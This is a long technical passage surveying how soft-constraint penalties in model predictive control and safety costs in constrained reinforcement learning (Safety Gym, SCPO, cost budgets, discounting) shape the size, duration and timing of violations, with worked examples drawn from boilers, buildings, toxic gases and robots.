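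Other plants have less favourable exchange rates, and the weights must work from every state the controller might encounter. Vada and colleagues compute such weights before the controller goes into service. The current state affects only the right-hand sides of the constraints, so the solutions of the linear program fall into a finite number of types, each covering one region of states. In each region, the ranking is correct only if the weights satisfy certain linear inequalities. An algorithm moves between neighbouring regions, collects these inequalities and computes weights that satisfy all of them. At each reading, the controller solves the linear program to find the slacks, then plans as usual with the limits relaxed by those amounts.

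One test of the method used a model of the top of a distillation column that separates gasoline from diesel, with four temperatures, five valve positions and one reading every 30 seconds. Limits on the temperatures over 40 predicted steps and on the valves over 5 gave 185 ranks. Only six of the 185 weights had to be above the minimum of 1, and the largest was 113.9. Doubling the weight from each rank to the next would have needed a largest weight of more than 10⁵⁵, which no solver could handle reliably. Finding the weights took 76 minutes on a 450 MHz computer.

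In the simulation, a disturbance pushed all four temperatures to the edges of their outer bands. All the soft limits held again from the third reading, one minute later. This is good evidence that the method works on a problem of realistic size, but a poor test of ranking the steps in time, because size and duration didn't conflict. Vada and colleagues report that in this column, minimising the violations early in the horizon also minimises the later ones. When they gave every step of a limit the same rank, which left only nine ranks, the simulation gave the same result.

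They note that their method recovers from the same set of starting states as the methods of Rawlings and Muske and of Scokaert and Rawlings when all the state limits, but none of the input limits, may be relaxed. The choice among the three methods then affects the pattern of the violation and the amount of computation, but not whether the plant recovers, at least while the model is exact.

### Counting the violated steps

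A designer who wants as few violated steps as possible, wherever they fall, has to minimise their count instead of the duration. This again takes 0–1 variables, now one variable bₖ for each step k. The usual formulation minimises the sum of the bₖ subject to sₖ ≤ M·bₖ, where M is larger than any possible slack, so the slack can be nonzero only where bₖ is 1.

For the drum, the smallest count is 2. Removing 2 cm and then 1 cm of water achieves it, with slacks of (5, 2). Removing 2 cm, adding 1 cm back and then removing 2 cm also achieves it, with slacks of (5, 0, 4). In this second plan, the level returns to its limit for one step and then exceeds it again. Duration and lexicographic ranking both rank the first plan higher, but the two plans have the same count.

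Minimising the count is also much harder than minimising the duration. With 40 steps, the violation can end at only 41 different times, counting the case with no violation, but there are about a trillion ways to choose which steps are in violation. Solvers avoid checking them all by first letting each bₖ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the count. The smallest allowed value is then bₖ = sₖ/M, so the relaxed problem minimises the total slack divided by M, which is a linear penalty. The resulting bound is weak. With M = 20 cm, it is 7/20 = 0.35 for the drum, while the true answer is 2. A smaller M tightens the bound but rules out large violations that may be unavoidable. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

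### Comparison with soft constraints

*Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints*, by Løvaas, Seron and Goodwin, reports that Scokaert and Rawlings showed that a peak penalty can perform poorly and be hard to tune, especially for plants with inverse response, and proposed penalizing the violation at every step instead. The drum example supports this advice. The table assumes that the water can fall by at most 2 cm per step, that the horizon is long, and that ordinary costs matter only in the first row.

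| Scheme | Slacks (cm) | Steps in violation | Peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time only | 5, 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Shortest time, then smallest peak | 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Later steps ranked first | 5, 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Linear penalty | 5, 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Quadratic penalty | 4.5, 2.25, 1.13, … | no end | 4.5 | 9 |
| Peak penalty | 3, 3, 3, … | no end | 3 | no bound |

The last three rows follow the same pattern as the invented plant's three limits, because a centimetre of slack removes half as much excess water at each step as it did at the previous one. Under the quadratic penalty, the violation never fully ends, but it stays below 0.1 cm from the seventh step onward. For most purposes, the quadratic penalty is a good compromise between the first rows of the table and the last.

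Rawlings tested a quadratic penalty on a second plant with inverse response, which has three states. The controller planned 20 steps ahead with no limit on its input, and each state started at 1.5. He ran the simulation with penalty weights of 1, 10, 50 and 100 and obtained a range of trade-offs between the size and duration of the violation. With all four weights, the plant closely followed the first plan, whereas under the peak penalty in the earlier example, the boiler's controller cancelled its own correction at every reading.

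The weight, however, controls the trade between size and time only indirectly, by setting how much the violation matters relative to the ordinary costs. In the drum example, the table leaves those costs out, so every quadratic weight gives the same slacks, and none gives the shortest violation or the lowest peak. A designer who wants a particular point on the Pareto curve has to change the shape of the penalty or constrain the duration directly.

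Afonso and Galvão compared a minimal-time controller with a soft constraint for their frictionless vehicle. The minimal-time controller started to brake earlier and brought the vehicle back within all its limits sooner. But their soft constraint, as written, has one slack for position and one for speed over the whole horizon, so it penalises the squares of the two peak violations. The vehicle's position is furthest outside its limit at the start, so one would expect a peak penalty to give a slow recovery. The comparison doesn't show that a penalty on every step would also be slower than the minimal-time controller. Afonso and Galvão also say they chose the weights purely for illustration.

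### Replanning after a disturbance

As long as the plant follows the model, the rest of the old plan is still available at the next reading, so the shortest remaining violation is at least one step shorter than before. Vada and colleagues use this to prove that, under their ranking, all violations end within as many readings as there are ranks. For the distillation column, this guarantees recovery within 185 readings, or about an hour and a half, whereas recovery in the simulation took one minute. Zeilinger, Jones and Morari use the same argument in *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* for slacks with a penalty at every step. They shift the old plan forward by one step and add a zero at the end.

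A disturbance can break the countdown, more easily under some schemes than others. Suppose half a centimetre of unplanned water enters the drum between the first reading and the second. Under the ranking, the controller has already removed 2 cm, so the excess is 1.5 cm instead of 1. The controller can still remove this in one step, and the violation lasts two steps as planned, with slacks of (5, 3). The controller that minimised the peak has removed only 1 cm. Its excess is 2.5 cm, more than it can remove in one step, so the violation lasts three steps. To lower the peak, it had left so much water for the second step that removing it already needed the pump's full capacity.

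If 1 cm of unplanned water enters at every step, the difference is much larger. The controller that minimises the peak removes 1 cm, measures an excess of 3 cm again, and makes a new two-step plan to recover. This repeats at every reading, so the level stays 4 cm over its limit indefinitely. Under the ranking, the slacks are 5 cm, 4 cm and then 2 cm at every later step. Neither controller recovers, but the lasting violation is twice as large when the controller minimises the peak.

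Both would do better if their predictions included the inflow. Rawlings recommends estimating constant disturbances from the measurements and adding them to the predictions, so that the controller plans for the extra water instead of only correcting for it after each reading. A controller without such an estimate can still be stable. Zeilinger and colleagues prove that, for disturbances up to a certain size, their soft-constrained controller keeps the plant within a distance of its target that depends on the size of the disturbance. Even within that distance, the plant can stay slightly over a limit for as long as the disturbance continues.

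Sometimes a disturbance is so strong that the plant has no steady state within its limits, for example when water enters the drum faster than the pump can remove it. The violation then has no shortest duration. Rawlings relaxes output limits to allow temporary violations but advises against relaxing them when calculating the steady target, because the controller would then steer the plant toward a state that violates the limits continuously. He prefers to treat the lack of a feasible target as a sign that something is wrong with the process.

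## Matching the penalty to the harm

Rawlings left the user to decide how large a violation to accept in exchange for a shorter one. The choice depends on how the violation causes harm. A room that is 4 degrees too warm makes people uncomfortable for as long as it stays warm, but a vessel that is 4 bar over its limit may burst in the first second.

### Discomfort in kelvin-hours

Building engineers often measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, where a difference of one kelvin is the same as one degree Celsius. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as

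> C = Δt · Σ [max(0, L − T) + max(0, T − U)].

Here T is the room temperature at each step, L and U are the comfort bounds, and Δt is the length of a step in hours. This is a linear penalty that already corrects for the sampling interval, so one degree for six hours counts the same as six degrees for one hour. If each step lasts an hour, a plan's kelvin-hours equal its total slack, so plan B is the best of the four recovery plans for the overheated room.

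Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, prefer kelvin-hours to the share of time outside the bounds, which doesn't distinguish a shallow excursion from a deep one. They also point out that indices of how people feel require further assumptions about the occupants, while kelvin-hours require only a temperature record. This makes kelvin-hours convenient, but it doesn't establish that six degrees outside the bounds for an hour feels as bad as one degree for six hours. Their controllers penalise the squared slack, although they report the results in kelvin-hours.

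TM52, the British guidance on overheating, tests a room against three criteria. According to Designing Buildings' *Overheating guidance for buildings*, a room may be at least 1 degree over its comfort threshold for at most 3% of occupied hours, and its weighted exceedance must stay at or below 6. The third criterion caps the temperature itself. According to IES's *Adaptive Comfort Criteria*, the weighted exceedance covers a single day and depends on both the size and duration of the temperature rise, and a room counts as overheated if it fails any two of the three criteria.

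One room can score much worse than another on one of the three measures but only slightly worse on a different one. A planning document for a London building, *Adaptive Overheating Report (CIBSE TM52)*, lists two offices that both fail the assessment. Each is allowed to exceed the comfort range for 38 hours. The first exceeds it for 410 hours and the second for 101, a ratio of about 4. Their worst days score 22 and 17, a ratio of only 1.3. They spend 134 and 4 hours above the absolute maximum, a ratio of more than 30.

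### Toxic gases

For a toxic gas, the balance between concentration and time depends on the gas. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the rule

> toxic load = cⁿ · t,

where c is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), t is the time in minutes and n is an exponent for each substance. Exposures to the same gas with equal loads should do equal harm. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* gives sulphur dioxide an exponent of 2. Breathing 965 ppm for 5 minutes is then as dangerous as 279 ppm for an hour. Either exposure would severely distress almost everyone in the area and might kill highly susceptible people.

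Multiplying the concentration by ten and cutting the time to a tenth multiplies the load by 10ⁿ⁻¹. The load is unchanged at n = 1, ten times as large at n = 2, and a thousand times as large at n = 4.

When the concentration varies, the load is the sum of cⁿ over time. Suppose the slacks of the four recovery plans are concentrations of a leaked gas, in ppm, over successive minutes, with a limit of zero. The exponents in the table come from HSE, and the concentrations are invented. Bold marks the lowest load in each row.

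| n | Gases | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon monoxide, phosgene, methyl isocyanate | 7 | **5** | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | Chlorine, ammonia, sulphur dioxide | 49 | 17 | **14** | 20 |
| 4 | Hydrogen sulphide | 2,401 | 257 | 98 | **80** |
| 8 | Carbon dioxide | 5,764,801 | 65,537 | 6,818 | **1,280** |

Plan B is best for phosgene, plan C for chlorine and plan D for hydrogen sulphide. At high exponents the largest concentration accounts for nearly all of the load, so the rule behaves almost like a peak penalty.

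The preferred plan changes from B to C at an exponent of about 1.5 and from C to D at about 3.4. For chlorine, *Estimating Health Effects of Accidental Releases of Toxic Chemicals* reports widely accepted values of about 2 to 3, but mentions later work that suggests a lower value. Plan C is preferred throughout the range of 2 to 3. HSE derives its exponents mostly from animal tests and usually assumes an exponent of 1 when it has no data.

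That default can be badly wrong for short exposures. For sulphur dioxide, scaling from HSE's one-hour figure alone with n = 1 gives an equivalent 5-minute concentration of 279 × 12 = 3,348 ppm, three and a half times the figure HSE gives.

A toxic load ranks exposures, but it isn't proportional to the number of people harmed. HSE lists one load for conditions on the verge of causing deaths, which it bases on about 1% mortality in animals, and another for 50% mortality. For chlorine the second load is 4.5 times the first, and for carbon monoxide it is only 1.4 times. A designer who wants to weigh deaths against other considerations also needs to know how mortality changes with the load.

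The rule also uses the whole concentration, while slack measures only the excess over a limit. If the limit is L and n = 2, a slack of s raises the load per minute by

> (L + s)² − L² = 2Ls + s².

The matching penalty therefore has both a linear and a quadratic term. If the limit is 10 ppm and the plans stay exactly at the limit whenever they don't exceed it, the added loads are 189, 117, 134 and 220. Plan B is then the best for chlorine, but a penalty on the squared slack alone would still choose plan C.

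Even for a single gas, the right shape depends on which effect matters. The National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2004) sets its mildest guideline level for chlorine at the same concentration for every exposure duration. This is partly because the response in the study behind it seemed to depend on concentration rather than time. A penalty for mild effects would therefore depend on the peak concentration, while HSE's rule for severe harm depends on the squared concentration and the exposure time.

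### Bursting vessels

In the simplest model of a bursting vessel, only the highest pressure matters. If the bursting pressure is known exactly, the harm is zero below it and total above it. A hard limit with a safety margin suits this harm better than any soft penalty.

A peak penalty makes more sense when the bursting pressure is uncertain. Suppose a vessel with a soft limit of 10 bar will burst somewhere between 10 and 20 bar, with every pressure in that range equally likely. A peak of 4 bar over the limit has a 40% chance of bursting it, however long the pressure lasts. The expected harm is therefore proportional to the largest slack, as is the peak penalty.

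The computer should carry past violations forward for this vessel, although doing so was a mistake in the overheated room. If repeated loading doesn't weaken the metal, a vessel that has survived 4 bar over its limit will survive it again, so only a higher pressure adds to the risk.

### Rules that count exceedances

Counting violations suits a harm that is the same for every violation, such as having to discard a batch of medicine no matter how far it strayed from its specification. Regulators also use counts for harms that vary with the size of the violation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881 on ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2024) limits the daily average of PM10, particles up to about 10 micrometres across. The standard for 11 December 2026 allows the average to exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre on at most 35 days a year. By 2030 the limit falls to 45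 micrograms, which the average may exceed on at most 18 days a year. According to EUR-Lex's *Cleaner air for Europe*, countries can postpone the 2030 deadline until as late as 2040 in certain cases.

Under the 2030 rule, a day at 46 micrograms counts as much as a day at 300, and 18 exceedances are allowed. A city that wanted only to satisfy the count would let the worst days get worse and spend its effort on the days near the limit. It would choose plan A from the four recovery plans because that plan has only one violation, of size 7.

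The directive's other standards limit this incentive. It caps the yearly average of PM10 at 20 micrograms per cubic metre from 2030, and a single day at 300 instead of 45 raises that average by 0.7. It also sets an alert threshold at a daily average of 90.

The directive measures ozone differently for people and plants. To protect people, it counts the days on which the highest eight-hour average exceeds 120 micrograms per cubic metre. To protect vegetation, it adds up the hourly excesses over 80 micrograms between 8:00 and 20:00 from May to July. This total is a sum of slacks, like a total in kelvin-hours. Its target is 18,000 microgram-hours per cubic metre, equivalent to exceeding the threshold by about 16 micrograms in every counted hour.

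### Two views of what a penalty is for

So far the aim has been to make the penalty equal the harm, measured in the same units as the other costs. The optimiser then breaks a limit only when the benefit exceeds the harm, so an elective violation is a good decision. Many control engineers instead treat the penalty as a tuning device. They take the limit as already decided and set the weight high enough to prevent elective violations, whatever the harm.

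Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* summarises a similar distinction in law from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A sanction makes a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, but a price does not. The summary suggests that the size of a reasonable sanction may matter less than choosing the right standard, because most people obey a reasonable law anyway. An optimiser does not satisfy soft constraints by default, so the size of its penalty does matter.

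Liebeskind and colleagues measured how much electricity the two approaches use in a simulated 192-square-metre Brussels house with a heat pump. In their objective, a weight of 2 makes one kelvin-hour of discomfort equivalent to 8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. To imitate hard comfort bounds, they gave the MPC controller a weight of 1,000, or 4,000 kWh per kelvin-hour. Nobody values comfort that highly, but a weight meant to enforce the bounds only has to exceed the exactness threshold.

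Over two-week test periods, the larger weight reduced the average violation from 6.47 to 4.34 kelvin-hours but used 6.8% more energy, or about 13 kWh for each kelvin-hour avoided. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, the controllers used less than 0.6 kWh more for each kelvin-hour avoided. A resident who would use at most 8 kWh more to avoid a kelvin-hour would therefore prefer the weight of 2. Some of the remaining violation was unavoidable because a test period could start outside the bounds and the house had no cooling.

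### A harm that is nearly flat at first

The two views conflict most when small violations do almost no harm. For example, the pump that runs best at 3 bar has a soft limit of 1 bar. If a slack of s does harm of s⁴/2, exceeding the limit by 0.1 bar does harm of 0.00005 and lowers the ordinary cost by 0.39.

If the penalty equals the harm, the pump runs 1 bar over its limit, with an ordinary cost of 1 and harm of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A linear weight of 5, as before, keeps the pump at its limit, where the total is 4. That tuning weight prevents a very small harm but loses most of the available benefit.

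The same weight penalises large violations too lightly. At 3 bar over the limit, the penalty is 15 but the harm is 40.5. Suppose a disturbance means the controller must accept either one step at 3 bar over or four steps at 1 bar over. The single step has the lower linear penalty, because its total slack is 3 rather than 4, but it does about 20 times as much harm. Raising the weight doesn't change which option has the lower penalty, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

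Disturbances strengthen the case for respecting the limit. Suppose the actual pressure is always 1 bar above or below the planned pressure, with equal probability. The average total, including harm, is then 6 if the planned pressure is 1 bar over the limit and 5.25 if it is at the limit. Planning a violation uses up the margin that would have absorbed the disturbance.

The best target is about 0.46 bar over the limit, which gives an average total of 4.5. Matching the penalty to the harm still gives the best result, but only if the controller's model includes the disturbance; otherwise, the cruder tuning weight does better.

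### When the harm curve is unknown

Designers rarely have a formula for the harm. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learning controllers for buildings, which found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. Their own results suggest that a designer could learn more by running the controller at several weights, working out how much energy it would take to avoid each further kelvin-hour, and asking the owner where to stop. The owner then judges a few concrete trade-offs instead of a whole curve.

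Shi and Jones let the user set a budget for the average violation instead of a penalty weight. After each step, their controller compares the measured violation with the budget and updates a running balance. If violations have stayed under budget, the controller plans for a temperature band wider than the real one, by up to 1 degree in the simulations. If they have gone over, it plans for a slightly narrower band.

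In a simulated house with a violation budget of 0.02 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, the average violation was 0.0198. Three other prediction models gave almost the same result. With the largest sensor and forecast errors and a looser budget of 0.05, the average was only 0.043, because the cap on widening the band stopped the controller from using the whole budget. Shi and Jones also ran three six-day tests in an occupied Swiss home, where the average violation stayed close to or below the budget.

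A budget fixes the amount of violation but not its pattern. An average of 0.02 kelvin-hours per step could come from a constant excess of 0.08 degrees, or from an excess of 8 degrees for 1% of the time. The user still has to decide whether these two patterns are equally bad.

A designer who is unsure of the exponent of a toxic load can look for a plan that does reasonably well across the plausible range. Of the four plans for the leaked gas, plan C's load is at most about 23% above the lowest for any exponent from 1 to 4. Plan B's load can be more than three times the lowest, and plan D's can be twice as high as the lowest. But choosing a plan this way protects only against harms within the assumed range. If the slacks were pressures in a vessel that bursts at 2.5 bar over its limit, every plan except D, including C, would burst it.

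## Safety costs within an agent's episode

An MPC controller plans a whole sequence of slacks and can apply any penalty to it, including one on the largest slack. A learning agent receives its safety cost one step at a time, and most training methods only add these costs up over the episode. The designer therefore has to build the penalty's shape into each step's cost.

### Scoring a step

Suppose a robot strays into a forbidden area on its way to a goal. Over five steps, its depth inside the boundary is 1, 3, 2, 0 and 4 cm. The table shows four ways to turn these depths into safety costs.

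| Cost of a step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Episode total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the robot is inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Squared depth | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Depth beyond the deepest point so far | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are the violation count, the total slack, the sum of squares and the peak. Addition can produce all four, but the peak, in the last row, also requires a record of the deepest point so far. The count and the peak are equal here only by chance, since the count is in steps and the peak is in centimetres.

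Designers of learning agents often set a cost budget instead of a penalty weight. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) recommend this approach in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and safety costs. They argue that a designer can't tell before training which weight will give the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

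Some training methods adjust the weight automatically, raising it while the agent is over its budget and lowering it while the agent is under. If the weight settles, it equals the budget's shadow price, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow. The designer still has to choose the shape of the penalty.

### A budget of 25 unsafe steps

With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, however large each violation is. A car that drives 1 km/h over the speed limit for 25 steps uses the whole budget, as does one that drives 60 km/h over for 25 steps. Driving 1 km/h over for 26 steps exceeds the budget.

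Such a budget can even encourage deep violations. Suppose a delivery robot earns one extra point of reward at each step for every km/h over its speed limit. It can go at most 10 km/h over, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Each budget allows 250 extra points per episode, so only the pattern of speeding differs.

| Cost of a step | Budget | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if over the limit | 25 | 25 steps at 10 km/h over |
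| Excess speed | 250 | any pattern with a total of 250 |
| Squared excess speed | 625 | 100 steps at 2.5 km/h over |
| Rise in the episode's highest excess | 2.5 | 100 steps at 2.5 km/h over |

When the cost is the number of steps spent speeding, a robot that is already speeding can go faster at no further cost, so it goes as fast as it can. When the cost is the square of the excess speed, each extra km/h at a given step uses more of the budget than the last, so the robot spreads its speeding over the whole episode. When the cost is the excess speed itself, reward and cost rise in proportion, so the pattern depends on whatever else affects the reward.

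Benchmarks can mix these conventions. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added robots and obstacles to Safety Gym. The hazards are circles or spheres that a robot can enter, and the cost is its depth inside. The pillars are solid, and the cost is 1 for every step the robot touches one. For a pillar, an average cost of 0.1 per episode means one step of contact in every ten episodes. For a hazard, it could mean one step per episode at a depth of 0.1, or ten steps at a depth of 0.01.

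A safety cost also covers only the harms that the designer included. In the goal task of Safety-Gymnasium, a similar set of simulated tasks, the first level with hazards also contains a vase, which doesn't count towards the cost. Episodes there can last 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 unsafe steps would be 2.5% of a full episode.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that rare severe events and frequent mild ones can have the same total cost. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it over episodes. An episode whose longest run is 8 steps would then score worse than one whose longest run is 3, even if their total costs were equal.

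The length of the longest run of violations suits a harm that builds up during continuous exposure, such as overheating. It doesn't account for the depth of the violations, and an agent can shorten the run without becoming much safer. A robot with depths of (5, 5, 0, 5, 5) has a longest run of 2, while one with depths of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) has a longest run of 3, even though its violations are shallower.

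### Limiting the worst step

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), Zhao and colleagues' training method, uses the last row of the first table. They start by requiring the expected cost to stay below a limit w at every step. An episode of 1,000 steps then has 1,000 constraints, and they estimate that the computation grows nearly as the cube of the number of steps. SCPO replaces these constraints with one limit on the largest cost in the episode. MathWorks' single shared slack saves computation in the same way.

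SCPO turns the maximum into a sum:

1. A running maximum M starts each episode at zero.
2. After a step with cost C, the increment is D = max(C − M, 0).
3. The algorithm adds D to M, which is then the largest cost so far.
4. At the end of the episode, the increments add up to the episode's largest cost.
5. Training keeps the expected value of this sum at or below w.

For the robot in the forbidden area, M takes the values 1, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The sum is useful because the existing theory of training under a cost budget applies to sums. An increment depends on what happened earlier in the episode, so the agent receives M along with its ordinary observations.

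The limit on the expected maximum is stricter than the original requirement. If one randomly chosen step out of ten has a cost of 1 and the others have none, the expected cost of each step is 0.1, but the expected maximum is 1.

In each round of training, the agent then runs several episodes with its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The algorithm uses these episodes to estimate how changes to the policy would affect the reward and the sum of increments. It picks the most rewarding change that meets the limit and stays within a "trust region", which caps how far the new policy may differ from the old one. The estimate of the sum includes a margin for error, which grows with the length of the episode. If no change within the region meets the limit, the algorithm makes one aimed only at reducing the increments.

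Zhao and colleagues prove that every policy produced this way keeps the expected maximum within the limit, provided each update solves its optimisation problem exactly. In practice, they approximate the problem using a few sampled episodes.

### Experiments with SCPO

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods, all but one of which take safety into account. The table gives the average total safety cost per episode at the end of training for four of their tests.

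| Robot and obstacles | No safety constraint | Lowest of the seven others | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0.428 | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.541 | 0.294 | 0.143 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.309 | 0.004 | 0.042 |

In these four tests, SCPO's reward was within 3% of the unconstrained method's. SCPO had the lowest total cost in 12 of the 14 tests for which Zhao and colleagues give full figures. The exceptions were two of the three drone tests. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

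The results are good evidence that SCPO can train safer robots in these tasks, but they are little evidence about the effect of a peak limit. All the safety methods had a cost limit of zero. Costs are never negative, so a total of zero and a maximum of zero both mean that the robot has no violations. The constraints therefore allow the same policies, and the tests compare how close each method gets to them. With a positive limit, a constraint on the total and a constraint on the maximum would allow different behaviour, as they did for the delivery robot.

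The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a maximum either. According to Zhao and colleagues, the competing methods that train under a cost budget fail because they minimise a discounted total, which gives later costs less weight. SCPO both uses a maximum and drops the discount, so either change could explain part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues plot the episode's largest cost only for SCPO, and compare the methods by total cost and cost per step.

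Rankings of these methods also vary between studies. Ray and colleagues found that Constrained Policy Optimization, an earlier trust-region method with a budget on the total cost, did poorly compared with methods that adjust a penalty weight. But Zhao and colleagues found that it had a lower cost than the adjustable-weight method they used in 9 of their 14 tests.

A limit on the expected maximum can still allow a very large cost in a few episodes. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the successor to SCPO, which limits the mean of the episode's largest cost plus k times its variance. They report that it handles the constraints of simulated robots much better than existing methods.

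Their formula has the same problem with units as the weighted penalties. If an engineer measures depth in centimetres instead of metres, the mean becomes 100 times as large and the variance 10,000 times as large. The engineer then has to divide k by 100 to keep the same balance.

### After the peak has passed

An increment is zero whenever the cost is no higher than the episode's previous maximum, so how long a violation lasts after it peaks does not affect SCPO's constraint. The following consequences are derived from this, not experimental results.

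Suppose a learning agent controls the room that starts 6 degrees over its limit and can cool by at most 2 degrees per step. The agent's first increment is at least 4. Its increments are (4, 0, 0, 0) whether it then holds the room at 4 degrees over or returns it to its limit as fast as possible. If the agent earns a reward of 0.1 per step for each degree of excess, perhaps because a warm room saves electricity, its best policy under a limit of 4 on the expected maximum is to stay at 4 degrees over for the whole episode.

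Lowering the limit doesn't help, because no policy can keep the maximum below 4, and a policy that stays at 4 comes as close to the limit as one that recovers.

The replanning controller with a peak penalty would recover even if it earned the same reward as the agent, because its penalty covers only future slacks, whereas the agent's running maximum covers the entire episode.

With costs of 0 or 1, the effect is more extreme. The first contact with a pillar raises the maximum, M, to 1, and later contacts in the episode add nothing. A robot that leans on the pillar until the end has the same maximum as one that brushes it once. The expected maximum is therefore the proportion of episodes with any contact.

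One unavoidable violation can also loosen the limit elsewhere. If a gust of wind pushes a drone 3 cm into one hazard, the drone can then go up to 3 cm into any other hazard without raising the maximum violation. The shared slack linked temperature and pressure in the same way. This would rarely show up in SCPO's tests, because the robots can usually steer around the hazards and get no reward for going deeper into them.

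Another approach to safe control, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, uses the largest cost from the current state onwards. At the start of an episode this equals the sum of increments, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but later the two can differ. When the room is 4 degrees over, the largest future cost is 4 if the agent stays and 2 if it cools at full power. A training method that reduces this cost at every state, not only at the start, would favour recovery. Zhao and colleagues chose the sum because it lets them prove bounds on the maximum, which they consider difficult with the reachability value.

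The zeros after the peak also make training harder. SCPO uses a neural network to predict how much further the maximum will rise, and the correct prediction for most steps is zero. Zhao and colleagues discarded many of these steps so that zero and nonzero values were equally common in the training data. In a drone test with eight hazards, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero.

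### Safe steps that offset unsafe ones

If a safety cost can be negative, safe steps can offset unsafe ones, as with negative slack. The same can happen with costs that are never negative, if a step counts as unsafe only when its cost exceeds some threshold.

Suppose a step is unsafe when its cost exceeds 0.5, and the designer gives a ten-step episode a budget of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Nine steps with a cost of 0.4 and one with a cost of 1 add up to 4.6, so the episode is within budget even though one step was at twice the threshold. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, warn that low costs at other steps can hide a large one. They instead add up only the amounts by which steps exceed the threshold, which gives this episode a violation of 0.5.

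Their algorithm first finds the potentially unsafe states, meaning those where no available action is certain to keep the agent from reaching an unsafe state later. It computes these backwards from the end of the episode. A car too close to a wall to stop in time is in such a state even before it hits the wall. While the agent is outside these states, it considers only actions that will keep it outside.

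In a potentially unsafe state, the algorithm ignores the safety cost and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so it does nothing to keep a forced violation shallow or short. The total excess would differ between braking and accelerating into the wall, but the algorithm doesn't use it to choose between them.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the accumulated violation grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. Training for 100 times as many steps raises this bound only about tenfold, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. The bound applies to the summed depth of the violations, so a few severe violations or many slight ones could produce the same total.

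*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for costs that depend on both the state and the action. Its algorithm can start without a known safe policy, although one must exist. The paper proves that the violation again grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes, and more slowly if unsafe actions exceed the threshold by a clear margin. The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the experiments use synthetic examples.

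Their measure stops a low cost at one step from offsetting a high cost at another, but it still averages the random outcomes of a single action. An action whose cost is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a mean cost of 0.5, so it never counts as a violation when the threshold is 0.5.

### Discounting

Many training methods discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward or cost t steps away is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, so a violation has a weight of 0.37 at 100 steps and less than 0.01 at 500. Ray and colleagues describe both discounted and undiscounted totals as usual choices. The same budget sets a different limit on violations depending on which total it applies to.

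Consider an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a discounted budget of 25. The arithmetic allows very different numbers of unsafe steps:

- If they all come at the start, the budget allows 28.
- If they are evenly spaced, it allows about 250, or one step in four.
- If they all come at the end, it allows 862. The agent only has to be safe for the first 138 steps.

An undiscounted budget would allow 25 unsafe steps in every case. Someone who trains an agent with a discounted budget of 25 may therefore count far more than 25 unsafe steps, even though the agent has met its constraint exactly.

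Discounting encourages an agent to postpone violations when the reward for a violation comes before its cost. If both come at the same step and have the same discount, waiting reduces them equally. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point now by skipping a recharge, which will force it to block a fire exit 100 steps later. Without discounting, a penalty of 2 for blocking the exit makes skipping the recharge a loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty counts for only 0.73, so the robot skips the recharge.

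Discounting the cost increments would also distort SCPO's maximum. If the cost first rises from 0 to 4 at step 100, the 0.99 discount that Zhao and colleagues use for the reward would shrink that increment to less than 1.5. They therefore leave the increments undiscounted.

### Ending the episode early

When safety costs add up over an episode, ending the episode stops them, so an agent may prefer an early end to a safe recovery. Suppose a walking robot is inside a hazard and loses 2 points in training for each unsafe step. Walking out takes 8 unsafe steps, for a penalty of 16. Falling over takes one unsafe step and ends the episode, for a penalty of 2. Falling therefore scores better unless the robot can earn more than 14 further points by staying upright.

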